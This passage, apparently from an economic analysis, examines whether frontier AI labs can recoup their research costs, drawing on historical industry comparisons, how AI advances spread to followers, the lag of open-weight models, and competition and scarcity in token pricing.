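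Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan's at Princeton, disagrees about the cause. He thinks railway, electricity and telecoms companies kept little of the value they created mainly because governments regulated them. If he is right, the labs could do better than those companies as long as governments don't control their prices.

His explanation works best for electricity, where a local supplier has no competitors and a regulator sets what it may charge. It works less well for railways, fibre and airlines. The Pennsylvania Railroad's price war came ten years before Congress created a federal railway regulator in 1887. Fibre prices fell because there was far too much of it. The United States stopped controlling domestic air fares in 1978, and airline profits have remained low. Competition between companies with similar products and expensive equipment explains these three cases better than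 regulation does.

The survey has the weakness described at the start of this section, because Narayanan and Kapur chose six industries whose outcomes they already knew. Also, most of the builders were not innovators. Airlines buy their aircraft from manufacturers, and few railway companies had invented anything important. The four cases therefore show what tends to happen to companies that sell expensive capacity, which is part of what a frontier lab does, but they are weaker evidence about who profits from research.

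These industries also don't show that new companies building on the technology usually win. Greenstein's *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation* (2025) models firms that adapt a widely useful technology to their own business. Firms that make small, cheap improvements, such as local radio stations and newspapers, gain roughly in proportion to the business they already have. Firms that try something new can gain far more, but at high cost and with uncertain results. People remember successes like Sears, but a list of famous winners leaves out the firms that tried the same thing and failed.

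### Cloud computing and chip making

Narayanan and Kapur's two exceptions are cloud computing and chip manufacturing. Cloud companies have made it hard for customers to leave, even though computing power sounds as easy to copy as an airline seat. Customers build their software around one provider's databases and other services, pay a fee to move their data out, and often commit in advance to a certain amount of spending.

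The cloud companies borrowed this approach from business software, where gross margins have stayed at 75% or more for decades. Software costs almost nothing to copy, is hard for customers to replace, and stays useful for years after the developer has paid for it. An AI model costs money to run for every request, and a frontier model becomes outdated within months, so a lab would have to rely mainly on making it hard for customers to switch.

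TSMC keeps its profits because hardly any other company can make the most advanced chips, so designers such as Nvidia have almost nowhere else to go. Its factories, like railways, are very expensive to build, but no competitor has spare capacity of the same quality to undercut it with.

### Research that paid its funder

Drug companies regularly profit from research they paid for. A drug is a particular molecule, so a patent can define exactly what others may not sell, and copying is easy to detect. A rival that wants to avoid the patent has to find a different molecule and run its own trials. When the patent expires, cheap copies reduce the profit, but by then a successful drug has often repaid its cost many times.

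Google's search engine had no such protection. It began as research at Stanford University, partly with public money, and its founders published the central idea in 1998. Google was not the first search engine, so it resembles the later entrants that did well in Golder and Tellis's study. But it then paid for a great deal of research itself and kept the results secret. More users also gave it more data on which results people clicked, which helped it improve. It earned its money from advertising, so it did not have to charge for searches.

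Google also paid Apple and other companies to make it the default search engine, spending $26.3 billion on these payments in 2021. In August 2024 a US federal judge ruled that Google had used such agreements to maintain an illegal monopoly. Some of Google's profit therefore came from controlling access to users, which Teece would call a complementary asset. Apple owned that asset and received part of the profit.

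Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) is best known for ideas that enriched Apple, Microsoft and the networking company 3Com. But Arora and his colleagues note that PARC's inventions close to Xerox's main business in copiers, such as the laser printer, repaid what Xerox had spent on the center, at least for a time.

### What separates the two groups

| Case | What kept rivals out | What kept customers from leaving | Result for the builder or funder |
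|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Little, where several lines served the same cities | Little, for large shippers | Good early returns, then many insolvencies |
| Electricity | Local monopoly | No other supplier | Regulators limited the profit |
| Fibre | Little | Little | Prices collapsed |
| Airlines | Little | Little | Thin profits |
| Cloud computing | Size of the investment | Services, exit fees, spending commitments | High profits |
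| TSMC | Skills that rivals could not match | Almost no alternative | High profits |
| Patented drugs | The patent | Few equivalent drugs | High profits until expiry, if the drug succeeds |
| Google search | Secret methods and data from users | Habit and default agreements | High profits |

The profitable companies all had something that stopped customers from buying an equally good product elsewhere for less. Heavy spending was not enough to make railway and fibre companies profitable. Companies also need the freedom to set their own prices, which electricity suppliers lacked despite being protected from competition. A company's income must then cover failed attempts and the cost of staying ahead, which drug companies with few successes struggle to do.

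EMI and Sony fit this pattern, although it was not derived from either case. Competitors ignored EMI's patents, and anyone could license the key patents behind Sony's battery. CATL, whose customers have to test a car and its battery together, does better.

Chip making shows the risk of relying on such protection for too long. Intel made the most advanced chips until the late 2010s, and its factories were as hard to copy as TSMC's are now. That kept new companies out, but it did not stop TSMC, an existing chip maker, from overtaking Intel.

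## How AI breakthroughs reach firms that did not pay for them

TSMC took about thirty years to overtake Intel, while the companies that follow the leading AI labs are usually a few months behind. A lab's advances reach them in four main ways: researchers publish papers, researchers take jobs elsewhere, developers release the weights of their models, and competitors train their own models on a stronger model's answers.

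### The Transformer

In June 2017 eight researchers working at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced a neural network design called the Transformer. Earlier language programs mostly read a sentence one word at a time. A Transformer compares all the words with each other at once, so many chips can share the work and much larger models become practical to train. Nearly all of today's leading language models use a version of it.

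The Transformer, like EMI's scanner, was cheap to invent. The largest model in the paper that introduced it trained for three and a half days on eight chips, which would cost about $1,300 at a rental price of $2 an hour per chip. Salaries and failed experiments must have cost much more, but far less than the billions that labs spend now.

Google obtained a US patent on the Transformer design in 2019 but did not use it to keep other labs out. OpenAI released its first GPT model (the T stands for Transformer) a year after Google's paper appeared, and ChatGPT in November 2022. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an essay in the Minnesota Law Review, points out that Google was the obvious candidate to monopolise AI in 2017. Google had the invention, plenty of money and enormous data centres, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

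Google did benefit from Transformers. It began using them to interpret search queries in 2019 and, like DuPont with nylon, had many existing products to put them into. By 2021 it had also built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but it lost its lead partly because it was cautious and did not open a chatbot to the public until 2023.

A reader can learn an idea from a paper but still has to pay to train a working model. The Transformer is therefore good evidence that ideas spread, but not that rivals benefited from Google's most expensive work.

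### Researchers who change jobs

All eight authors left Google. Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI, and the other seven started companies. Aidan Gomez's Cohere sells language models to businesses, Jakob Uszkoreit's Inceptive designs medicines, and Llion Jones's Sakana AI does research in Tokyo. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar started two AI companies together, and Illia Polosukhin's start-up became a cryptocurrency project. Noam Shazeer left in 2021 to start the chatbot company Character.AI. Google brought him back in 2024 through a licensing deal with Character.AI that reportedly cost Google $2.7 billion.

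Arrow noted in 1962 that employees take information with them to their next job. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, makes this easier than most places do because its law voids contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. A researcher who leaves is not allowed to take confidential files but will remember which experiments failed, and that knowledge can save a new employer months of work.

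AI breakthroughs can reach other firms when researchers leave a lab to start their own, and Anthropic is the most valuable firm founded this way. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, founded it with several colleagues in 2021. By May 2026, investors valued it more highly than they had valued OpenAI in March.

A new company can catch up with its founders' former employer within months. Two of the three founders of Mistral, a French company, had helped Meta build its first Llama model. They started Mistral in April 2023 and released its first model that September. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score. Mistral's first model scores 111, and Meta's largest Llama 2 model, released two months earlier with ten times as many parameters, scores 113. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart.

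Hiring experienced people is expensive. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta assembled a new team that summer, and its Muse Spark model of April 2026 scored less than three points below the best model then available. Meta also spent heavily on chips, so hiring explains only part of that result.

If labs bid a researcher's salary up to nearly what their knowledge is worth, the researcher keeps most of the benefit when that knowledge spreads to another lab. The researcher's old lab loses its secret, and the new lab pays close to full value for it.

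### Open-weight models

A company that downloads an open-weight model gets the result of someone else's training run for little or nothing. In July 2026 the five models developers used most on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all open-weight models from Chinese companies, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter makes it easy to switch models, so its customers probably choose cheap ones more often than most companies do.

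American application companies also use these Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee spent seven months investigating why, and questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. The committees found that companies chose the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

These companies benefit from research they did not fund, as the claim about application companies predicts. But most of the models come from followers, not from the frontier labs. The supply of free models may also shrink, since the House committee reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

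Open weights also reveal only part of how a model was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found none with a full account of its training data. Users can run and adapt such a model, but to build its successor they would have to work out much of the training process themselves.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, which first appeared in 2025, gives a formal model of why a developer might choose to be open. The developer sets a fee and a degree of openness, which covers documentation, tools and rights as well as weights. An application company then adapts the developer's model for its users. A rival developer arrives in the next period, and the application company can stay or switch.

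Openness makes the first model cheaper to adapt, so the application company invests more and uses the model more. But some of the published tools also work with the rival's model, which makes it easier to switch. The company's experience makes switching harder, because it has learned the first model's strengths and failures.

Suppose that adapting the first lab's model costs the application company 10 if the lab is secretive and 6 if it is open. A year later, experience with the model has cut the cost of staying with the first lab to 5. Moving to a rival lab costs 8 if the first lab was secretive, but only 4 if it was open. If both labs charge the same fee, an open lab wins more business in the first year but loses the customer in the second. If experience cut the cost of staying to 3, the lab could be open and still keep the customer.

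The developer's best strategy depends on how valuable this experience is. If it is worth little, the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee while it can, and accepts that the customer will leave (the paper's "Harvest" strategy). If it is worth more, the developer keeps the high fee but publishes less ("Defend"). If it is worth a great deal, the developer charges a low fee so that the customer uses the model heavily and learns a lot about it, which lets the developer be more open again ("Dominate").

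Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but released Muse Spark only through its own apps and a paid service. That looks like a move from Harvest to Defend. A simpler explanation is also available, that Meta had just caught up with the frontier and had more to protect. The paper doesn't test its model against data.

The case for application companies is stronger in an extension of the model where they can reuse their experience after switching labs, because it is then harder for a lab to keep them as customers. Cursor combines AI models from several developers, so it has probably built skills that work with most of them.

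### Distillation

A lab that publishes no papers and keeps its weights secret still has to show customers its model's answers. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on those answers.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. They turned the answers into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. If each answer had cost 50 cents, all of them together would have cost about $2,500. OpenAI gets paid for the answers, but the buyer can keep using what its own model learned from them. Arrow pointed out the same weakness in selling any kind of information.

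The labs try to protect themselves by contract. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' output to build competing models, although distillation, which means training one model on another's output, is not in itself illegal. Contracts are hard to enforce against customers who hide who they are. The House committee says federal investigators found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

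On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials had already responded to the complaint in private talks in Chengdu that July. According to the official, they called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments.

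The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. The US official said the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Some evidence fits the American view. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models at designing web pages and apps in a ranking by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers gave it 41 software flaws to exploit. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. The Decoder, a German technology site,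 thinks this supports the accusation of distillation. American labs try to stop their models from helping with hacking, so a rival could not easily have collected good examples of it. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking skills.

Distillation is probably only part of the explanation. Developers can see from a model's answers what a good model would write, but they learn little about how to train one with less computing power, which Chinese developers are good at. Reuters also notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

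### What it costs to follow

Goldstein and Salib argue that training the best AI model is enormously expensive, but matching it six months later is cheap. Their first reason is that better methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of ability about every eight months. Their second is that ability rises slowly with computing power, so a developer who accepts a slightly worse model can spend far less.

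Over six months, the halving alone cuts the cost of following by only about 40%, so a follower would still pay 60% of what the leader paid, close to the 65% that Mansfield found for imitating ordinary industrial products. The rest of the saving has to come from accepting a slightly worse model. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power and methods six months newer has the equivalent of about a sixth of the leader's training run, so its model is more accurately described as "nearly as good" than "just as good".

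The essay's main example is DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model from December 2024. DeepSeek put its training cost at about $5.6 million, against more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepSeek calculated its figure by multiplying 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, as if it had rented the chips for just the final training run. The figure leaves out earlier research, failed experiments and salaries.

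Goldstein and Salib accept that DeepSeek's figure for V3 omits research, but reply that OpenAI's figure does too. They add that anyone can now train a model as good as V3 for around $5 million, because DeepSeek has done the research. They are right about copying V3, but few customers would want that model today. A company that wants to follow the current frontier needs new methods, and somebody has to pay for the experiments that find them.

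Comparing computing power avoids some of these accounting problems. By Epoch AI's estimates, V3's training run used about a sixth as much computing power as GPT-4's, and V3 is the better model. The dollar costs differed by a factor of about 18, so cheaper computing and different ways of counting explain the remaining factor of about three. V3 also came out 21 months after GPT-4, much more than six. GPT-4o, from May 2024, is a fairer comparison. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, scores GPT-4o at 95.5 on a set of tests and V3, released seven months later, at 94.1.

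A newer pair of models supports the essay better. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K2.5 less than six months later. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's index and Kimi K2.5 scores 148, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computing power as GPT-5, though it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative.

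Spending on the research behind the training run is harder to compare, but companies' total spending on computing gives some idea. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, though some of that went on serving Anthropic's many customers. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 still reached GPT-5's score eight months after GPT-5 appeared.

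Following therefore seems to cost about a tenth as much as leading, not a twentieth as V3's figure implies. That is well under the 30% limit in the hypothetical example of a copied product. But an AI follower also depends on the leader, because it has far less computing power for its own experiments.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. For each day, it measured the time since the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

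Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up if chance could explain the difference between the scores. If the open-weight model had to score higher, the average lag would be six months.

The choice of tests affects the estimated gap even more. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked only two months behind. DeepSeek itself acknowledged a gap of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

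CAISI's results suggest that the difference comes from the choice of tests. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 solved 96–97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 96–100%, so these tests barely separate good models any more. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model for public tests but not for one they have never seen. Epoch AI says its own estimate may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

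How far open-weight models lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's model first reached that level. By 3 December nobody had released a better open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better one, and then it drops.

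This makes trends easy to misread. In June 2026 the AI company Doubleword extended a line through one popular index and found that the gap would vanish on 3 December. In the same post, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026 (2026)*, it explained that the average gap across 18 tests had stayed at just under five months. Raschka published his 93-day estimate on 3 December, the date the extended line had given for the gap to vanish.

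More recent estimates for particular skills mostly put open-weight models further behind closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers computer security, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports results on a test of questions about photographs of furniture assembly. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, compared the length of the tasks that open-weight and closed models can complete.

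| Estimate | What it measures | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many tests, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many tests, average for January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests, two of them private | 8 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
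| Barry, October 2026 | Computer security | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best American open-weight model | 6 months |

The gap shows no steady trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap has grown by a month. In computer security, the gap narrowed from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months in the summer of 2026, according to Britain's AI Security Institute. Raschka's figures for the gap on the day of release rose from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, then fell to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026.

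Even if open models stay the same number of months behind closed ones, the difference in ability can be large. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a popular index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. But the top closed score had just jumped to 60.

The length of a lab's lead determines how quickly it must earn its money back. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on a model and can charge a good price only until an open-weight model matches it. To break even, it must earn $125 million a month above the cost of serving customers if its lead lasts eight months, and about $333 million a month if it lasts three. In practice, some customers will leave sooner because they don't need the best model, and others will stay longer because switching is a nuisance.

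### What the labs keep to themselves

The frontier labs now reveal much less than Google did in 2017. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld details of the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google's AI division was holding back strategically important papers for six months. Epoch AI can estimate the computing power behind many Chinese open-weight models, but it has no figure for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Pro.

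Some of the labs' most valuable knowledge may be hard for outsiders to copy. Goldstein and Salib say that progress now depends mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. The labs therefore compete to build practice environments with hard problems and reliable ways to check the answers. Customers never see these environments, although a rival can build its own.

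Labs also hold back some of their strongest models, for safety or commercial reasons, and may use them in their own work. The published comparisons leave these models out, so the true gap is probably larger than estimated.

Holding a model back may not delay rivals for long, however. The House committee cites a September 2026 report in which an American lab said Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Rivals had few opportunities to train on its answers, yet Zhipu caught up in this one skill about as fast as followers usually match models that anyone can buy.

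## Whether competition keeps the price of AI models near cost

A follower that matches a lab's model does the lab little harm unless customers switch or the lab cuts its price to keep them. The prediction of low prices rests on the Bertrand paradox, which goes back to a theory the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1883.

Suppose two labs sell equally good models at $10 per million tokens, and each lab's cost is $2 per million. A lab that cuts its price to $9.90 earns 10 cents less per million tokens but doubles its sales, so the two keep undercutting each other until both charge $2.

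The billions that the labs spent on training don't affect this price, because a lab can't recover any of that money by turning away a customer at $2.10. Economists call the result a paradox because two sellers are enough to produce it.

Most firms escape the paradox because their products differ or their customers find switching inconvenient. Narayanan and Kapur think the market for AI models comes unusually close to the theory. They point out that labs have similar models and costs, that customers can switch easily, and that hundreds of public tests let customers see how alike the models are. They add that a lab can serve customers anywhere, whereas a railway was sometimes the only one in a town. Labs can also change their prices freely and, in their view, are unlikely to collude.

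Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe labs squeezed between powerful suppliers and customers who leave easily, which fits the same theory. If a chip maker raises its price, every lab's costs go up and the price of tokens rises too, but the extra money goes to the chip maker. Agreeing to charge more would not help the labs either, because customers would turn to open-weight models. In May 2026, a million output tokens cost $1.15 from the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 and $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

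### How long a lead has to last

Even if Bertrand is right about matched models, a lab can earn back the cost of developing a model while that model leads. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and the lab replaces it after 12 months. After the cost of serving customers, the lab earns $1.5 billion a month while the model leads and $0.25 billion a month once a rival matches it.

If the lead lasts *L* months, the lab earns 1.5*L* + 0.25(12 − *L*) billion dollars. It breaks even when this equals $10 billion, which happens at *L* = 5.6 months. With a three-month lead the lab loses $3.25 billion, and with an eight-month lead it gains $3 billion. Most estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier lie between three and eight months, so the lab could make or lose money.

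The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. Each row below changes one number and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Lead needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 months |
| Development costs $5 billion | 1.6 months |
| Development costs $15 billion | 9.6 months |
| Development costs $20 billion | Impossible: leading for all 12 months earns $18 billion |
| The leading model earns $1 billion a month | 9.3 months |
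| The leading model earns $3 billion a month | 2.5 months |
| A matched model earns nothing | 6.7 months |
| A matched model earns $0.5 billion a month | 4 months |

A matched model that earns nothing is Bertrand's case. The $0.25 billion in the example comes from customers who stay out of habit.

If development costs grow 2.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier training runs, the next model costs $24 billion. The lab still breaks even with a 5.6-month lead only if its monthly earnings also grow 2.4-fold.

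### Whether customers see the models as the same

The best evidence on how customers choose AI models comes from the marketplace OpenRouter. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's records with data on how companies use models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, many at young companies, so they are not typical buyers.

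Open-weight models are the closest match to Bertrand's identical products, since more than 20 companies offered some of them. They cost about 87% less than closed models with the same test scores. But companies offering the same model charged quite different prices, partly because some ran it faster.

Open-weight models handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025, even though closed models with similar test scores cost eight times as much. The open-weight share rose to 45% in August and was back to a quarter by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the tests miss real differences between models, or that buyers worry about privacy and support.

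Buyers became much more willing to use open-weight models in 2026. The models' share of paid tokens rose from 32% in January to 70% in October, according to OpenRouter data in Nicolas (2026), *The moat is moot*. Closed models still received 72% of spending in October.

Some jobs also need more capable models than others. On an index where the best model scored just over 0.7 in December 2025, the models used for programming averaged 0.51 and those used for translation averaged 0.32. About nine-tenths of all tokens came from models scoring 0.6 or less. A translation company may find a dozen models interchangeable, while a programmer with a hard problem may have only one or two suitable models.

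### How easily customers switch

None of the ten models that OpenRouter's customers used most in December 2025 existed in February. Leadership among the labs also changed quickly. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's passed 40% by midyear, and xAI took customers from both with a cheap coding model in late August.

Much of the switching, however, was between versions from the same lab. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell only slightly. A model can therefore become obsolete within months without its lab losing many customers.

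Companies on Azure moved between models less than OpenRouter's customers did. In mid-2025 slightly more than half of them used only one model in a given month, down from over three-quarters two years earlier. Most of those that used several still put more than 90% of their work through one, and Demirer and colleagues interpret their use of the others as experimentation. But Azure then sold few closed models besides OpenAI's, so its customers had less choice.

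Switching has probably become easier since. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that developers increasingly send easy tasks to cheap open-weight models and keep expensive ones for hard tasks. Coding tools such as Cursor and data platforms such as Databricks now include software that chooses the model for each task.

A lab could make it harder for users to leave by having its system build up a memory of each one. In an interview with Epoch AI, Garicano called this the main exception to his view that the market for models will stay competitive, and he wanted users to be able to take their data with them. Memory matters more for people who use a product like ChatGPT than for a company that sends each request to a model separately.

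### How far prices have fallen

The price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Over three years the market also became less concentrated, going from the equivalent of about two equal-sized sellers to about five.

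Du finds that the trend in prices changed in May 2024 and attributes the change to competition. The statistical test shows only that the trend changed around then, and better chips or methods could also have changed it.

Falling prices don't by themselves show that prices are near cost, because costs have also fallen. If serving a million tokens becomes a hundred times cheaper and the price falls a hundredfold, the lab's gross margin stays the same.

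In 2025 the frontier labs rarely undercut each other openly. Weighted by use, the prices of closed models changed in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. Anthropic sold Claude 4 Sonnet at the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so customers got a better model for the same money. The average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant.

Labs cut prices much more sharply in 2026. According to the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80% to win customers. His *A Change in AI Strategy* (2026) reports that token prices fell 41% between July and early October while use rose 50%. If both figures cover the same customers, spending fell about 11%.

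Peterson describes a similar pattern at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps. Vercel's customers used nearly twice as many OpenAI tokens in July 2026 as in June, but the value of those tokens at list prices rose only about 15%.

The price cuts do seem to have helped OpenAI. Tunguz credits them, along with OpenAI's decision to resell other developers' models, for annual revenue that was approaching $70 billion, close to Anthropic's. This is the incentive in Bertrand's theory, where a lab gains by cutting its price even if the cut reduces the labs' combined earnings.

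### Whether more use makes up for lower prices

Narayanan and Kapur don't regard cheaper tokens as a problem in themselves, because customers may buy so many more that total spending rises. This effect is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

Demirer and colleagues measured how token use responds to price by comparing companies that run the same open-weight model. When one company cut its price by 10%, its customers used about 12% more tokens, so its revenue barely changed. Some of that extra use came from competitors running the same model, so a cut by every company would increase use by less. In the short run, lower prices probably reduce total spending, though over several years customers may find many new uses.

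Spending on OpenRouter grew in 2026 even as prices fell, which looks better for the labs, but the growth had stopped by November. From early January to mid-November, the average price of a paid token fell 83%, use rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Some of this growth came from new customers and some from AI agents, which can call a model many times to finish one task, so lower prices explain only part of it. In the latest four-week comparison, use was up 39% and spending was flat.

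If a lab sells tokens at cost, even a tenfold increase in sales gives it no extra money for research.

### The scarcity argument

Bertrand's theory assumes that a lab can serve every customer it wins. Suppose there are 100 customers and each lab has enough chips for 60. If one lab undercuts the other, it can serve only 60 customers, and the other 40 have to buy from its rival, which can still charge $10. So neither lab gains much by cutting its price. Francis Edgeworth, an economist at Oxford, pointed out this limit in 1897.

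In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that demand for frontier models exceeds supply. Anthropic had so little spare computing power that it restricted its coding tool, Claude Code, to customers paying at least $100 a month. They expect the shortage to last for the foreseeable future, so that each frontier lab can charge what its tokens are worth to customers.

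They also think open-weight models are clearly worse for real office work, regardless of their test scores. Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens but put little pressure on Opus, which cost $25. List prices exaggerate this difference for some work. An AI agent rereads the same material many times, and Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for text its system has already stored. SemiAnalysis estimates that it pays about $0.99 per million tokens for Opus on such tasks, averaged over input and output.

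It reports that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to more than 70% in the first months of 2026, which means the price of its tokens went from about 1.6 times the cost of serving them to more than three times. Anthropic had cut the price of Opus by two-thirds in November 2025, but better chips and software reduced its costs even faster. Many customers then moved from the cheaper Sonnet model to Opus, and Anthropic announced Mythos at five times the price of Opus.

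These are outside estimates from a company that sells research on the AI industry and was spending on Claude at a rate of $10.95 million a year. Anthropic's own accounts broadly support them. Nicolas reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and put the cost of providing its services at $4.8 billion, a gross margin of about 85%. One analyst got about 65% after including fees to cloud partners and the computing used by free customers in the cost. Even at 65%, Anthropic charges nearly three times what it costs to serve its customers, so the price of its models is not near cost today.

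Some of this margin may come from lower costs that rivals could not yet match. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's newest systems can produce at least 17 times as many tokens per chip as an older generation, for about 70% more money. If the same output costs one lab $1 and its rival $2, the first lab can charge $1.99 and keep 99 cents. Its advantage disappears when the rival installs the same chips.

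### Whether scarcity will last

Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to end as companies build more data centres and find ways to run models with less computing. Early American railways also earned good returns until construction caught up with demand.

The shortage could still last for years. AI chips took 9% of the output of TSMC's most advanced production line in 2025, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite forecasts of 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Once AI takes nearly all the output, the supply of AI chips can grow only as fast as TSMC adds capacity. In the example, a lab replaces its model every 12 months, so two or three years of high prices could pay for several models, but not for the ones after that.

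When the shortage ends, prices could fall below the full cost of providing the models, including the computing contracts. Anthropic has to make minimum payments on those contracts even if its machines sit idle, so producing one more token on an idle machine costs it almost nothing extra, and it gains from selling at nearly any price. Railway and fibre companies cut prices to fill empty capacity for the same reason.

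OpenAI's price cut on Luna suggests that scarce computing power already supports the prices of some models less than others. A lab with no spare computing power has no reason to cut prices to attract more customers, so OpenAI probably had room to serve more people with a model like Luna, even if the largest models were still in short supply.

### Staying ahead

Nicolas agrees with critics that any single model soon loses its value, but he thinks a lab doesn't need to protect a model it is about to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI release a new model about every eight weeks, and open-weight developers need roughly twice as long to catch up.

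He supports this with OpenRouter's prices. In January 2026 closed models cost $1.21 per million tokens and open-weight models $0.28, a ratio of 4.3. By October the prices were $0.52 and $0.084, a ratio of 6.2. Customers were paying a larger relative premium for closed models even though open-weight models had improved.

The premium grew as a ratio but fell in dollars, from $0.93 to $0.44 per million tokens, and a lab pays for research in dollars. Closed models' share of spending also fell, from about 90% to 72%. But total spending grew so much that OpenRouter's customers spent roughly six times as much on closed models in the autumn as in January. The averages also mix very different models and tasks, so the ratio doesn't show what buyers would pay for a better version of the same thing.

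The bigger difficulty is that a lab has to stay ahead of other frontier labs as well as open-weight developers. In the invented example, a lab that spends its $10 billion a year on frequent releases and leads all year earns $18 billion, a gain of $8 billion. If two labs spend this much and each leads for six months, each earns $10.5 billion, which barely covers its costs. If three labs share the lead equally, each earns $8 billion and loses $2 billion.

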